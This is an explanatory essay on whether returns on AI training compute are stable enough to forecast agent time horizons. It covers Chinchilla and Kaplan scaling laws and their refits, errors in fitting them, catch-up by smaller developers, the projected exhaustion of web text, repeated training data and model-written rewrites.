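# Whether returns on AI training compute are stable enough to forecast agent capabilities

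## What it means to forecast agents from training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For leading language models it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Over the same years AI systems have gone from short exchanges of text to software tasks that take a skilled person hours. Many forecasters reason that developers will keep adding compute, that more compute makes better models, and that better models can carry out longer tasks on their own. On this reasoning, if you know how fast compute will grow, you can work out how long a task an AI system will manage a few years from now.

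Earlier forecasts used compute to predict when a single event would happen. Ajeya Cotra's "bio anchors" report estimated how much compute it would take to train a system with general human-level ability, and arrived at a median date of 2050, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts. Newer forecasts track the length of tasks AI can complete. People disagree about how far to trust these forecasts, and they point to errors in both directions. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that extrapolations greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks AI can complete. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reviewed software engineering predictions she had made from the trend seven weeks earlier and judged them much too conservative.

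### Terms

Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Loss is the average error of those predictions, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Lower loss is better. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that relates loss or another measure of performance to compute, the amount of data, or the size of the model (its number of adjustable parameters). "Law" is a strong word for these formulas, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes as regularities within a controlled family of experiments.

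Post-training follows pretraining, and its most relevant part here is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as writing a proof or a piece of code, and the training procedure rewards success. Training compute includes the computation used for RL but excludes inference compute, which is the computation a finished model uses when it runs, for instance to write out long reasoning before it answers. This exclusion is a problem for forecasts based on training compute alone because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

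Algorithmic progress means improvements in method or data quality that reduce the compute needed to reach the same performance. If a new method matches the old method's performance with a quarter of the compute, the gain is a factor of 4. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain, so $10^{25}$ FLOP with the new method amount to $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of effective compute.

An agent is a model that uses tools (a web browser, a command line, a store of notes) over many steps to complete a task with little human help. Its time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long each task in a collection takes a human expert, then fits a curve that gives the agent's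 chance of success at each length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50%. Because length is measured in human working time, an agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

### The return on compute

The forecast needs a number that converts growth in compute into growth in time horizon. Call it the return on compute: the percentage rise in time horizon for a 1% rise in training compute while algorithms stay the same. Economists call such a ratio of percentages an elasticity. With $H$ for the time horizon, $C$ for training compute and $A$ for the gain from algorithmic progress, it is

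$$r = \left.\frac{\partial \log H}{\partial \log C}\right|_{A}$$

With an illustrative value of $r = 0.5$, a 1% rise in compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.5%, a fourfold rise doubles it (because $4^{0.5} = 2$), and a hundredfold rise makes it ten times as long. If the horizon depends only on effective compute, and $r$ is the same at every level of effective compute, the relation is a power law, $H = k(AC)^r$, where $k$ is a constant. On a plot with logarithmic axes, it is a straight line of slope $r$.

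The condition about algorithms is easy to forget, and forgetting it can cause large forecasting errors. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms contribute another factor of four, so that effective compute grows sixteenfold. With $r = 0.5$, the horizon grows fourfold a year. Someone who plots the horizon against training compute alone would see both growing fourfold and conclude that the return is 1, twice its true value. This mistake doesn't affect the forecast as long as both inputs keep growing together. But if compute levels off while algorithms keep improving at the same pace, a forecast based on the plot would show no growth, while the horizon would actually double every year.

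### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that "scaling will continue" may mean any of these:

1. Capability will keep rising.
2. Capability will rise at a constant rate.
3. Compute causes the rise.

Capability can keep rising even as its growth rate falls towards zero. For example, if the time horizon doubles this year, grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ next year, and each year after that grows by the square root of the previous year's factor, it will rise every year but never reach four times its present length. A new model that beats its predecessor is therefore good evidence that the rise is continuing, but almost no evidence about its rate.

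A forecaster also needs the constant rate to predict when anything will happen. Epoch AI's *the case for multi decade ai timelines* describes the usual argument, which it disputes, in which forecasters measure the speed of progress and the distance left to some threshold, then conclude that the time remaining is short. METR's measured trend, a steady exponential from 2019 to 2025, is the best-known rate that forecasters use this way. But a steady trend over time doesn't show what caused it. Compute grew steadily over those years, and so may have other things, such as the number of researchers and the money that developers spent on data.

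The causal claim matters for predicting what would happen if compute grew more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This conclusion depends on compute driving the trend. A test of causation would ideally compare models that differ only in compute. Even if compute caused the entire rise, each doubling could produce a smaller gain than the last.

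### How a return can be unstable

The simplest possibility is gradual decline. Suppose the return is 0.5 over the next hundredfold increase in compute, 0.4 over the following one and 0.3 over the one after that. A horizon of one hour would grow to 10 hours, then 63, then about 250, whereas a steady return of 0.5 would take it to 1,000. The decline would be hard to detect early. After the second hundredfold increase, the horizon would be 63 hours instead of 100, and measurements of long horizons are much too noisy to distinguish the two. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026.

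A return can also change suddenly when developers change the training method. The obvious candidate for such a change is the September 2024 arrival of reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. This makes it plausible that the return on compute changed too, but the size of that change is unknown because these rates measure progress per year, not per unit of compute.

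A forecaster would like to know whether a new method shifts the line that relates compute to capability or tilts it, a distinction from an essay on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter. A method that doubles the horizon of every model, large or small, shifts the line. The horizon grows by twice its usual factor in the year developers adopt the method, and growth returns to normal the next year. A method that raises the return from 0.5 to 0.6 tilts the line, so its benefit keeps growing with compute. A hundredfold increase in compute then lengthens the horizon about sixteenfold instead of tenfold. A year or two of data may well be consistent with either a shift or a tilt. The same uncertainty applies to training models specifically to act as agents. METR's original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), allows that such training in 2024 and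 2025 could have been a one-time boost, though it treats faster growth than the 2019–2024 trend as more likely.

Data quality is one of the inputs that nobody outside the developers can measure well. According to the newsletter essay, most of what people call algorithmic progress might come from better data, though this is uncertain, and a few methods that save more compute the larger the training run also play an important part. Suppose the horizon grows in proportion to $C^{0.3} D^{0.2}$, where $D$ is spending on data, and developers always raise $D$ in proportion to $C$. An outsider who sees only compute would measure a return of 0.5. If developers then run out of useful ways to spend money on data, the measured return falls to 0.3, the return on compute alone, with no warning in the compute figures.

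The division of training compute between pretraining and RL can mislead in a similar way, and there is little public data on it. A tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total by only 9% if RL starts at 1% of the total, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if RL starts at half. Scaling up RL therefore adds little to total compute at first and much more later, so any early gains from it seem to require almost no extra compute. *metr time horizons now 10x year* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that growth in time horizons will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a sizable fraction of compute spending.

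### Diminishing in which unit?

Altman (2025), in *Three Observations*, wrote that the intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it. Coming from the chief executive of OpenAI this was meant as encouragement, yet a logarithm is a textbook case of diminishing returns. The two readings are compatible, as some invented numbers show:

| Training compute | Test score | Time horizon |
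|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 hour |
| 10 | 60 | 3.2 hours |
| 100 | 70 | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 80 | 32 hours |

The first ten points of test score take 9 extra units of compute, the next ten take 90, and the last ten take 900, so the return in points declines steeply. For the same models, the time horizon multiplies by 3.2 at every step, which is a constant return of 0.5. But the horizon also shows diminishing returns when measured in hours gained per unit of compute, which fall by a factor of ten from the first step to the last.

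Even if each percentage increase in compute keeps producing the same percentage increase in the horizon, compute has to multiply repeatedly to keep the horizon growing at the same pace. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that efficiency must keep doubling for scaling to continue.

There may be no unit of AI capability that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure has this property, and time horizon is no exception. Fithian (2026) estimates in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that on METR's tasks, a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. A forecast of the time horizon still predicts something definite, but a doubling of the horizon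 can't be read as a doubling of intelligence or usefulness.

### Three years at two rates

If the time horizon doubles every 4 months, it doubles nine times in three years and grows by a factor of $2^9 = 512$. If it doubles every 7 months, it doubles $36/7 \approx 5.1$ times in three years and grows by a factor of about 35. A one-hour horizon would therefore grow to about 35 hours at the slower rate, a bit less than a working week, and to 512 hours at the faster rate, or about thirteen working weeks.

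Both rates are plausible. METR's figure for 2019 to 2025 is a doubling every seven months. Tenfold yearly growth, the LessWrong post's estimate from more recent models, is a doubling every 3.6 months. A moderate difference in the return is enough to move from one rate to the other. If effective compute grows sixteenfold a year, it doubles four times. A return of 0.75 then gives three doublings of the horizon a year, or one every 4 months, while a return of 0.43 gives one about every 7 months.

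An error in the starting point does much less damage than an error in the rate, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. A forecaster who overestimates today's horizon by a factor of two will place every milestone one doubling (4 or 7 months) too early, however far ahead the forecast runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* makes the same point about long-range forecasts. This is why it matters so much whether the return is stable.

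### The links between compute and long tasks

Several stages link training compute to the work an agent can complete, and the return can change at any of them. Pretraining compute lowers loss as long as there is enough good text to train on. Lower loss then has to raise test scores, and higher scores have to mean that agents can complete longer tasks. Checking the last stage requires a sound way to measure task length, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. How much longer the tasks become depends on the agent's error rate per step. Agents often have more trouble stringing actions together than performing any one of them, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes, so fewer errors per step may lengthen the tasks a great deal.

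RL and inference compute add capability beyond what pretraining provides, each with its own return. Better algorithms get more capability from the same training compute, and AI systems may speed up the search for such algorithms. Anyone who forecasts task length from future compute has to estimate each of these effects or assume that their combined effect will stay the same.

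## How pretraining compute lowers prediction error

The link from pretraining compute to loss has been measured the longest of all the links between compute and long tasks. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers (the kind of neural network behind most language models) with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell in a straight line on logarithmic axes as compute grew, and they saw no sign of the line bending at the highest compute they tested. The exponent was about 0.050, so ten times the compute cut the loss by only about 11%.

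Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of training text, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years, developers mostly favoured larger models too. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

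This turned out to be a poor use of compute. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training text. All three gave roughly equal growth in both, so ten times the compute calls for a model about three times larger and about three times as much text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions on 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

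Part of the disagreement comes from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model and estimated the effect of training on less text from the loss partway through a run, when the learning rate was still high. A shorter run with its own schedule would have reached a lower loss. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this distortion helped lead Kaplan and colleagues to favor larger models.

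### The formula and its floor

The third of the Chinchilla methods fits a formula to the final losses of all the runs:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The second term is the penalty for using a finite model, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. $A$ and $B$ set how large the penalties are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. With $\alpha = 0.34$, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the second term by $2^{-0.34} \approx 0.79$, whatever size you start from.

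$E$ is the irreducible loss. After the words "she opened the door and saw a", even a perfect predictor can't know which word comes next, so it would still have some loss. $E$ is lower for computer code than for poetry, because code is more predictable. No model has reached a loss as low as $E$, so researchers infer its value from the shape of the loss curve above it. Kaplan and colleagues didn't include this term in their formula, though they noted that loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. The loss above $E$ is the reducible loss, the only part that compute can lower.

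Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the same formula again. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a figure in the Chinchilla paper by reading the position and colour of each dot. Their values differ noticeably from the published ones:

| | $E$ | $A$ | $B$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published fit | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 |
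| Refit | 1.8172 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 |

In the refit formula, Gopher's size penalty is 0.05 and its data penalty is 0.13, so most of its reducible loss came from training on too little text. Chinchilla's two penalties are about equal, at 0.08 each, and their total is lower. By the same formula, a run that split compute optimally between model size and data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

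### What ten times the compute buys

To get from this formula to a return on compute, choose the $N$ and $D$ that give the lowest loss for a fixed budget $C \approx 6ND$. The best model size then grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and the best amount of text as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$. If you substitute these back in, both penalties shrink at the same rate:

$$L - E \propto C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

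The published exponents, rounded to 0.34 and 0.28, give a combined exponent of $0.0952/0.62 \approx 0.154$. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, since $10^{-0.154} \approx 0.70$. The refit gives a combined exponent of 0.178 and a cut of about 34%.

The effect of this small difference in exponents compounds. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute with the published exponents, the figure used in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), and about 49 times with the refit. Halving it twice takes about 8,000 times the compute with the published exponents and 2,400 times with the refit.

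The next table applies both fits to larger and larger budgets, starting from Chinchilla's and splitting the compute optimally each time.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Loss, published fit | Loss, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 1.85 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 1.80 | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| No limit ($E$) | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The refit predicts faster progress but leaves less room for it, because its floor is higher than the loss that the published fit predicts at a hundred times Chinchilla's compute. Some levels of loss are therefore attainable under the published fit but not under the refit, even though both are based on largely the same experiments.

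Whether these returns diminish depends on the unit of measurement, as it does for test scores and time horizons. In the refit column, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before (by 0.053, then 0.035, then 0.023), but always by 34% of the remaining reducible loss.

A power law has a constant percentage return by definition, so fitting one to training runs is not evidence that the return is constant. The evidence for stability is how closely the runs follow the curve, and Hoffmann and colleagues reported a slight bend at high compute in their estimates of the best model size.

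The formula also doesn't show how useful a given drop in loss is or how much the compute costs. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) interprets the compute in a scaling law as an abstract count of the model's work, which omits many details of how machines carry it out. On this interpretation, the practical burden depends on more than the count, since ten times the operations can cost less than ten times as much if hardware gets cheaper to run.

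### How fits go wrong

The published Chinchilla fit was wrong because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over their runs instead of summing them, which made the total so small that the fitting software stopped before finding the best values. One of the lead authors has since confirmed this. Besiroglu and colleagues had suspected a problem because the error bars were far too narrow. The Chinchilla paper put the exponent for the best model size between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would require about 600,000 training runs, and the team had fewer than 500. Rounding added further error, since shortening $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

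The published values also implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The refit gives about 20, which agrees with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varies the original analysis in several ways and also concludes that the guidance on splitting compute is robust.

This is reassuring for developers, who need to know how to divide a budget. Weng's *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning* presents the laws as a framework for that choice. It's less reassuring for forecasters, because the split depends only on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$, while the return also depends on their size. If both exponents are 0.3, model size and text should grow equally, and ten times the compute cuts reducible loss by 29%. If both are 0.4, the two should still grow equally, but the cut is 37%. Confirming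 the Chinchilla split, even many times, therefore wouldn't show which of these returns is right.

Small experiments add another source of error. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed papers on scaling laws and discussed how their conclusions vary with the equation, the training setup and the optimization method. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the survey found that many laws were hard to reproduce and that those based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable.

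Lourie and colleagues think poor tuning is the cause. Before training, a developer has to choose settings such as the learning rate, and the team varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each scale. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on larger ones, up to 268 million. With 4 combinations per scale, no law was visible. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated weakly, and with 256 it was accurate. How they counted parameters, which earlier researchers had argued about at length, made little difference.

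Small models are also harder to tune than large ones. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A hasty search will therefore probably leave small models further from their best loss than large models. The fitted line would then start too high, fall too steeply, and overstate the return on compute.

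Even with good tuning, two formulas can fit the same data almost equally well and make different predictions beyond it. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with an alternative that couples model size and data as Kaplan and colleagues did. Both explain more than 99% of the variation in one full collection of runs, but when *Skaling* extrapolates them to more data, the Chinchilla formula's error is more than twice the alternative's. When the formulas are fitted to an L-shaped selection of runs, the Chinchilla formula's error at the farthest extrapolation is about six times as large. The original Chinchilla work also extrapolated a long way. The largest budget in its fixed-compute experiments was $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and the Chinchilla model itself used almost 200 times as much.

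There's one more trap for anyone who reads loss off a total of training compute. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers sometimes train a smaller model on much more text because it will be cheaper to run. Take a model with a quarter of Chinchilla's parameters and four times its text. It needs the same training compute, but according to the refit its loss is what an optimal split would achieve with half as much. A forecaster who didn't know about the choice would mistake it for a fall in the return. (The formula also assumes that all the text is fresh, and repeated text is a separate problem.)

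### Reports that pretraining stalled

In late 2024 several news outlets reported that scaling was hitting a wall. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that this was true in a very narrow sense, because larger models were improving less on challenging benchmarks than their predecessors had (quoted in Willison, 2024). He thought the reports were false in a larger sense, because the techniques behind OpenAI's reasoning model o3 let developers also scale the compute a model uses after training.

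Pessimists about scaling had more to point to in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an unusually large model released early that year, disappointed many people who had expected a large improvement. Epoch AI then estimated that GPT-5, released in August, had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, also said that the age of scaling was over.

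I think defenders of scaling can fairly reply that this is weaker evidence about the return on pretraining compute than it seems, because none of it measures loss.

 

Suppose one generation of models is trained with 100 times the compute of the previous one, and the next generation with only 10 times the compute of that one. The refit predicts a 56% cut in reducible loss for the first and a 34% cut for the second. Users would notice a slowdown even though loss had fallen exactly as the scaling law predicted. Showing that pretraining had stalled would require a large, well-tuned run whose loss was above the predicted curve, and disappointing test scores would not be a substitute.

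With GPT-5, OpenAI could have moved spending from pretraining to areas such as reinforcement learning simply because the return there was higher, even if the return on pretraining was unchanged. But a forecast based on total training compute would have wrongly ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, the less capable model. Sutskever's claim is harder to test, because loss could keep falling as predicted without producing the abilities he thinks current methods lack.

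Research on pretraining has continued. Lourie and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, wrote in October 2026 that its cost had grown exponentially, and that experiments now account for most of the cost of developing a model, ahead of the final training run. This spending suggests that companies expect further gains from pretraining, although their expectations are weak evidence of what they'll get.

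### Whether cheaper models catch up

If each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the last, a developer who can't afford the increases may not stay far behind. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, work this out for two developers who both start with \$1,000, enough for about $10^{20}$ FLOP. One never raises its budget. The other raises it 3.57-fold every year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, so effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year for the poorer developer and 14-fold for the richer one. With a Chinchilla-style law, $L = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$, the gap in loss after $t$ years is

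$$\Delta L = 1070\left[(3.9^t \times 10^{20})^{-0.155} - (14^t \times 10^{20})^{-0.155}\right]$$

The gap rises to about 0.20 after a little over three years, when the richer developer is using 70 times as much compute as the poorer one. After ten years it's using more than 300,000 times as much, but the gap has shrunk to 0.09. By then the richer developer's error is close to the floor, while shared progress in hardware and algorithms keeps lowering the poorer developer's error towards the same floor.

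When the gap peaks depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent from Kaplan and colleagues, the peak comes after about ten years. In Gundlach and colleagues' own data, the gap between the best models that cost \$0.50 to \$1 per million tokens and the best models overall has been shrinking. When they compare models by number of parameters instead, the gap looks constant or even seems to grow, and they call the data inconclusive.

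They also doubt that the argument applies beyond imitating human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what a model learns, so the two developers might no longer be approaching the same minimum loss. In a competition, a tiny difference in loss might decide who wins.

Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the earlier paper, have since narrowed the claim considerably. They prove that the gap closes on any measure that rises with compute and has a ceiling, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap persists unless the measure grows extremely slowly (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute). They count time horizon among the measures where the gap persists.

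The same two developers illustrate this. If a model's chance of error at each step is proportional to its reducible loss, and its time horizon is inversely proportional to that chance, then the richer developer's model has a horizon about twice as long as the poorer one's when the gap in loss peaks. After ten years, the gap in loss has more than halved, but the richer developer's model has a horizon about seven times as long as the poorer one's. A shrinking gap in loss is therefore no reason to expect shrinking returns when forecasting the length of tasks that models can complete.

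## Whether training data will run out

More compute lowers loss at the expected rate only if there is enough training text. Under the Chinchilla formula, the best amount of text grows roughly as the square root of compute. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares model size to a telescope's aperture and the amount of text to its exposure time. A wider aperture can make up for a short exposure only to a point. In the formula, the penalty for training on too little text stays the same however large the model gets.

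If training compute grows fivefold a year, the amount of text needed for training grows about 2.2-fold. The supply of web text grows far more slowly, at 3% a year according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?*, a 2022 Epoch AI paper by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, revised in 2024. They estimated the number of pages in Google's index (about 250 billion), the plain text on an average page (about 7,000 bytes) and the length of a token (about 4 bytes). A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each figure put the index at about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% confidence interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion.

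Much of this text isn't worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) cited experiments in which filtering web text improved the resulting models, and judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of the text left after removing duplicates. They then multiplied the usable amount by 3 to 5, because developers can train on the same text several times, and arrived at an "effective stock" of around 300 trillion tokens. This figure already includes the benefit of repetition, so a forecaster who adds an allowance for repetition counts that benefit twice.

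The forecast of demand started from the largest datasets of the time, about 10 trillion tokens, and averaged two projections. One continued the historical growth of 2.4-fold a year. The other estimated how much text would be needed to train models with future compute budgets at 20 tokens per parameter. In the median projection, a single model would use the whole effective stock in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Training that model would take about $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, roughly a thousand times the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

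The date when training data would run out depends only weakly on how much text exists. The top of the confidence interval for the size of the indexed web is 16 times the bottom, but if demand grows 2.4-fold a year, 16 times as much text would last only about three years longer. For the same reason, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private text from social media and messaging apps would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They also consider using it a grave violation of privacy. Developers could not easily pay people to write more, either. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

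The projection assumes developers split compute optimally between model size and training data. If they instead trained smaller models on five times as many tokens per parameter, the shortage would arrive about a year earlier.

### Where the forecast stands in late 2026

The forecast's window opened in 2026, and two datasets that developers described that August are far below the limit. *Motif 3* (2026) reports pretraining on 12.5 trillion tokens and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) on 8.2 trillion, about as much as the largest datasets held in 2024. But these models may be well behind the frontier, and a leading developer could be using several times as much data. If the historical trend had continued, the largest datasets would now hold nearly 60 trillion tokens, still only a fifth of the effective stock.

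The forecast date has changed before. In the 2022 version, high-quality text would run out in 2026 (Fortune, 2024), but developers then found ways to get more out of the text they had. Elon Musk claimed that human training data had already run out in 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Models have improved a great deal since then, but this is weak evidence against his claim because much of the improvement came from post-training.

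The move towards reinforcement learning (RL) delays the shortage a little, because a model learning from its own attempts at tasks doesn't need more web text. If half of all training compute went to RL, pretraining would need $\sqrt{2}$ times less text, which would delay the shortage by about five months.

None of this rules out 2028. But some kinds of text can become scarce long before the whole stock does. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that datasets for mathematics, code and less common languages are often orders of magnitude smaller than what developers have the compute to train on.

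### Training on the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage is to go over the text more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters to find out how much this helps. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. From their runs they fitted a formula for the value of repeated text:

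$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

$U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of repeats (passes minus one), and $D'$ is the amount of new text that would be worth as much in a single pass. The constant $R^{*}$, which they estimated at 15.4, sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Four passes mean three repeats, so

$$\frac{D'}{U} = 1 + 15.4\left(1 - e^{-3/15.4}\right) \approx 3.7$$

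and the four passes are worth 3.7 passes' worth of new text. For 40 passes, with 39 repeats, the same calculation gives about 15. The longer run takes ten times the compute for a model of the same size but gets only four times as much out of the text. Even endless repetition would be worth no more than 16.4 passes' worth of new text.

The figure for 40 passes is probably too generous, because the formula cannot represent overfitting. With enough repetition, a model starts to memorize details of its training text that don't help it predict other text, and its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues also removed runs that clearly overfitted before they estimated the constant.

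Lovelace and colleagues instead add a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest version the penalty is proportional to $R \times N/U$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, so repetition does more harm to a large model with little text. They compared the formulas on a budget of 500 million unique tokens and $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP by training the model that each one picked out as best:

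| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better. The last model used the same compute as the first, but its loss was about 0.14 lower solely because it was larger and made fewer passes over the data.

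*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared repeated text directly with fresh text in models of 23 to 361 million parameters, and also found that repeats lost value quickly. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text, but by about five passes, at 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth only half as much as a new one. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues puts that point at about 25 passes. One pass at full value and four at half value add up to three passes' worth of new text, which is the bottom of the range that Villalobos and colleagues used for their effective stock.

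It's unclear how far these results carry over to frontier models, which are thousands of times larger. Chai and Xiong found that, with the amount of unique text fixed, the best number of passes over the text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The best number hardly changed when they increased the amount of unique text in proportion to the model's size.

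### Spending compute to save text

Developers with more compute than text can change how they train. Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. With standard training, extra passes over the text and larger models both led to overfitting, and the best loss was 3.75. They then increased weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorization, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. With this change, the loss kept falling as models got larger, towards a projected limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the projected limit to 3.17.

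They estimated that standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match this. The baseline already repeated its text, so this gain is in addition to any from repetition. But that figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best combination they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to standard training on 3.75 times as much text. Running five models also takes a lot of compute, but a single small model trained on text from a group of eight kept 83% of the group's advantage.

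The gain looked about the same at every dataset size tested, up to 1.6 billion tokens. If it stayed the same up to the trillions of tokens that developers use (a long extrapolation), it would postpone the shortage by about two years, since demand more than doubles every year. After that, returns would start to fall as they would have without the gain.

### Text written by models

Models can also write training text, usually by rewriting existing documents, such as turning a web page into a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. They can produce enough of it, as OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024. It's less obvious that a rewritten document can teach a model anything the original couldn't.

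To test this, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues trained models on 5 billion tokens of web text and had the models rewrite it (*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, 2026). They then trained new models of the same size on a mixture of the original text and the rewrites. The rewriting models could learn almost no outside knowledge, because the only other text they had seen was 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model to show them how to follow instructions. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new models still reached a lower loss than models trained only on the original text, however many times those models passed over it. The best share of rewrites in the mixture rose with compute, from 13% to 71% for the largest model.

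Rewritten tokens take more compute, however. When the rewriter is as large as the new model, producing a rewritten token and training on it takes about 10 operations per parameter, compared with 6 for an ordinary token. Roberts and colleagues counted this extra compute and still found that rewriting gave better results.

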